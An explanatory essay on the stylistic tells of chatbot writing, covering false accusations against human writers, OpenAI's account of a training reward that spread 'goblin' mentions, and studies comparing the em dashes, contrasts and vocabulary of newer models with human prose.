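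Mockery also changes the prose of people who write everything themselves. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, who is deaf and found a lifeline in writing as a child. When she answered a question about mental health on Reddit in three careful paragraphs, beginning and ending with an affirmation, another user replied that AI had written it. Her profile showed about a dozen such disputes in five months. Campbell has stopped using em dashes and now makes deliberate mistakes in her writing, which she calls "painful".

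When a writer who doesn't use a chatbot removes dashes and adds mistakes to avoid sounding like one, her readers get worse prose and no better information about who wrote it. Chatbot users can make the same changes just as easily, and Jagadeesan and colleagues mention tools that insert typos automatically. If both groups do this, mistakes are no longer evidence of a human writer.

Accusations can even push people towards chatbots. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' mathematical model, a writer decides how much of a text to leave to a chatbot and how many tells to edit out. She weighs the quality of the result against her effort and the penalty if somebody flags it. The following numbers are invented and exclude the time it takes to write the first draft.

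Suppose a writer is choosing between her own draft, which contains 5 stock phrases, and a chatbot's, which contains 20. Each phrase lowers a draft's quality by 1 point, but the chatbot's better arguments add 10. While nobody is looking for AI, her draft scores −5 and the chatbot's scores 10 − 20 = −10, so she uses her own.

Now readers begin to accuse anyone who uses even one of the phrases, and the harm to the writer's reputation is so great that she has to remove them all. Going through a text takes 9 points of effort, plus 0.6 for each phrase she replaces. Cleaning her own draft takes 12 points and leaves her with −12. Cleaning the chatbot's takes 21 and leaves her with 10 − 21 = −11, so she switches from her own draft to the chatbot's, with every stock phrase removed.

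This happens only if removing 20 phrases takes little more work than removing 5, and it affects writers whose own prose already contained some of those phrases. Other writers in the model respond by using the chatbot less, as their accusers would want, which can also make the text worse if the chatbot had been supplying the better arguments.

Writers can also disclose that they used AI, but few do. In Cokyasar's sample of full engineering papers, 3.7% of those from 2025 contained a statement that AI had helped with the writing. About four in five of these came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Because disclosure lowers trust, authors who aren't asked for a declaration have some reason to edit out the signs of AI writing instead.

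### How the goblins spread

Developers can change a habit for everyone at once, but first they have to find its cause, which can be hard. According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, staff noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025 but found the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

Most of the mentions came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions were to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explains some oddity but not why the model kept mentioning one kind of creature. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". They found that a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

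OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI describes a loop of five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its practice answers.
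4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for further training.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

After the fourth step, the word no longer depends on the original reward, because it is part of the material from which the model learns. The growth can also compound. If each round raised the rate by half, three rounds would more than triple it. (OpenAI doesn't say how fast the goblins multiplied.)

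Something similar may have happened with "delve". The raters Juzek and Ward recruited only slightly preferred abstracts with more chatbot words, but a loop like this could amplify even a slight preference. It could presumably also make a word less common. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* lists raters' reaction to overuse as one possible reason why GPT-4o-mini used the word slightly less. If so, public mockery can change a model by influencing its raters, without any decision by its developer.

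OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Staff found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics like "goblin", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this while testing it in Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures, and later published a command for users who wanted them back. An instruction like this works immediately but doesn't remove the habit from the model. OpenAI was still relying on one about five months after staff first measured the goblin mentions.

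### Dashes and contrasts

In November 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to follow users' saved instructions not to use em dashes. This helped people who knew that em dashes could give away chatbot writing and didn't want to be caught using it. Other users still got ChatGPT's usual punctuation.

By July 2026 the chatbots' punctuation had changed as well. The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to write versions of its articles from short summaries, without searching the web, and compared the results with the originals across 55,940 sentences. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the study. Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing*, a reprint of the magazine's article, reports that when the correspondent asked an older version of ChatGPT whether AI overused the dash, its answer began "Ha—great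 question!" The current version replied that dashes are "best used sparingly".

Negative parallelism has been harder to get rid of. A product manager at OpenAI acknowledged to Oremus that ChatGPT overuses it, which can feel formulaic. The Economist found that ChatGPT and Claude both used "not X but Y", "not only but also" and sets of three more than human writers.

A filter for the word "goblin" or for one punctuation mark is easy to write. "It's not X, it's Y" is harder to filter because it has no fixed words apart from the negation, and people need many sentences of this form, such as "The meeting isn't on Tuesday, it's on Wednesday." A developer who penalised only the most famous version might get a different version instead, much as Ace Linguist got more contrasts after telling ChatGPT to stop.

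Human writers haven't dropped the construction either. The number of corporate documents containing it doubled in the year people were mocking it. A host of the podcast Women talkin' 'bout AI searched a large collection of online news and found that "not just X, but Y" was 45% more common than in 2015. Some of that growth may predate ChatGPT.

### What the newest models write

Another study, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), covers more text and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Druck analysed 10,000 human articles and 90,000 by nine models on the same topics. The work was for Graphite, a marketing firm that helps clients appear in search results and chatbot answers. Graphite therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published the articles and results for others to check.

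The average strength of 11 well-known tells, such as "delve" and "landscape", fell by 21% to 50% across the three model families. Astra now uses such tells 29% less often than human writers. But each family has conspicuous habits of its own, as the table shows.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 88% below the human rate | Close to the human rate | Far below the human rate |
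| A favourite habit | Corrections such as "rather than" and "not just" | "Less X, more Y" comparisons | Intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" |
| Frequency compared with human writing | 12 times | 82 times | 13 times |
| Score for mannered prose (human = 1) | 1.2 | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |

Astra's corrections are related to negative parallelism. Druck's measure combines several phrases, so it doesn't show whether the famous "it's not just X" has become rarer in ChatGPT's writing while "rather than", which isn't mocked, has spread. The individual phrases Astra favours include "rather than" and "not simply", which is consistent with that shift. If it happened, the habit of correcting a view nobody had expressed has survived in a less recognisable form.

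The Economist and Graphite disagree slightly about Claude's dashes, and more seriously about whether AI writing is becoming more like human prose. The magazine concludes that it does so with every update, while Druck finds no consistent trend. Claude Opus 5's overall vocabulary is closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's, but Astra's is further from it than that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

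Their different human texts may explain part of this. The Economist mainly compared the AI texts with its own prose, which is written to one house style and carefully edited. It also checked them against articles from three American news organisations and excerpts from hit novels. Druck uses a broader collection of human articles, which he finds more personable and informal than the AI versions. A model whose prose becomes terser and more polished could therefore become more like The Economist but less like the average online article.

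The two studies also used different versions of the models, since The Economist ran its test before GPT-6 came out. That might explain Claude's dashes. Druck's evidence on the general trend is easier to assess because he names the models he compares, while The Economist gives no figures for its claim.

Neither study shows that complaints caused the famous tells to weaken. People mocked these habits because they were extreme in earlier models, and extreme habits tend to become milder when a developer trains a new model, whatever the public says. A fair test would be to match each mocked tell with an obscure one that the same older model overused equally, then see which declined more. Graphite's published data might make this possible. The link is documented at least for the goblins, because OpenAI describes the reports from employees and users that started its investigations.

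### How public knowledge goes out of date

Knowing the tells of chatbot writing becomes less useful with each release, and it never helped equally with all chatbots. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells besides the em dash, 65% of them unique to one model family. Someone who has learned to recognise ChatGPT by its corrections may miss Claude's use of phrases like "less like a performance and more like a conversation". Claude Opus 5 uses that pattern about 105 times as often as human writers do.

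Tells also change between models in the same family. Druck found around 3,700 tells in Astra's writing, slightly more than in the writing of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. "In addition" is 14 times as common in Sol's articles as in Astra's, and "need not" is 17 times as common in Astra's as in Sol's.

The 45% overlap makes the turnover look slightly faster than it was because it is a share of both models' tells combined. If each model had about 3,700 tells, they shared about 2,300, so a reader who knew all of Sol's tells would know about 62% of Astra's. If each later release kept the same share and no old tell returned, she would know about a quarter of the tells in the third new model, counting Astra as the first (0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.24).

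Readers know perhaps a dozen signs of chatbot writing, and those are the most likely to disappear. Writers can delete only the habits they have heard about, and developers hear most about the ones that annoy people enough to complain. Few people would complain about a phrase like "need not". Public knowledge may therefore go out of date faster than the full list of signs does. Alex Reinhart, a statistician who compared human and chatbot writing in early 2025, told WHYY that keeping up with new models was "a race" and that some of the patterns he identified had already become less common or disappeared in newer versions of ChatGPT.

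The em dash is already misleading evidence that ChatGPT wrote a text, because Astra uses about one for every eight that human writers use. Writers who, unlike Campbell, still use em dashes are most at risk of being falsely accused of using ChatGPT.

The thousands of new tells show that chatbot prose still differs measurably from human prose, but not that it is as easy to recognise as before. With 10,000 articles from each model, a computer can detect differences far too small for any reader to notice. Recognition depends on whether a few of the differences are striking enough for people to notice and remember. A newspaper with a strong house style would probably also have a long list of tells if someone compared it with the rest of the press.

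A model can lose the well-known tells without writing more like a human. Human writers use some em dashes, so a model that uses almost none still differs from them. Astra has fewer of the well-known tells than human writers do, yet its vocabulary as a whole is slightly further from theirs than Sol's was. A reader who checks only for "delve" and dashes would find less to object to in Astra's prose than in many people's.
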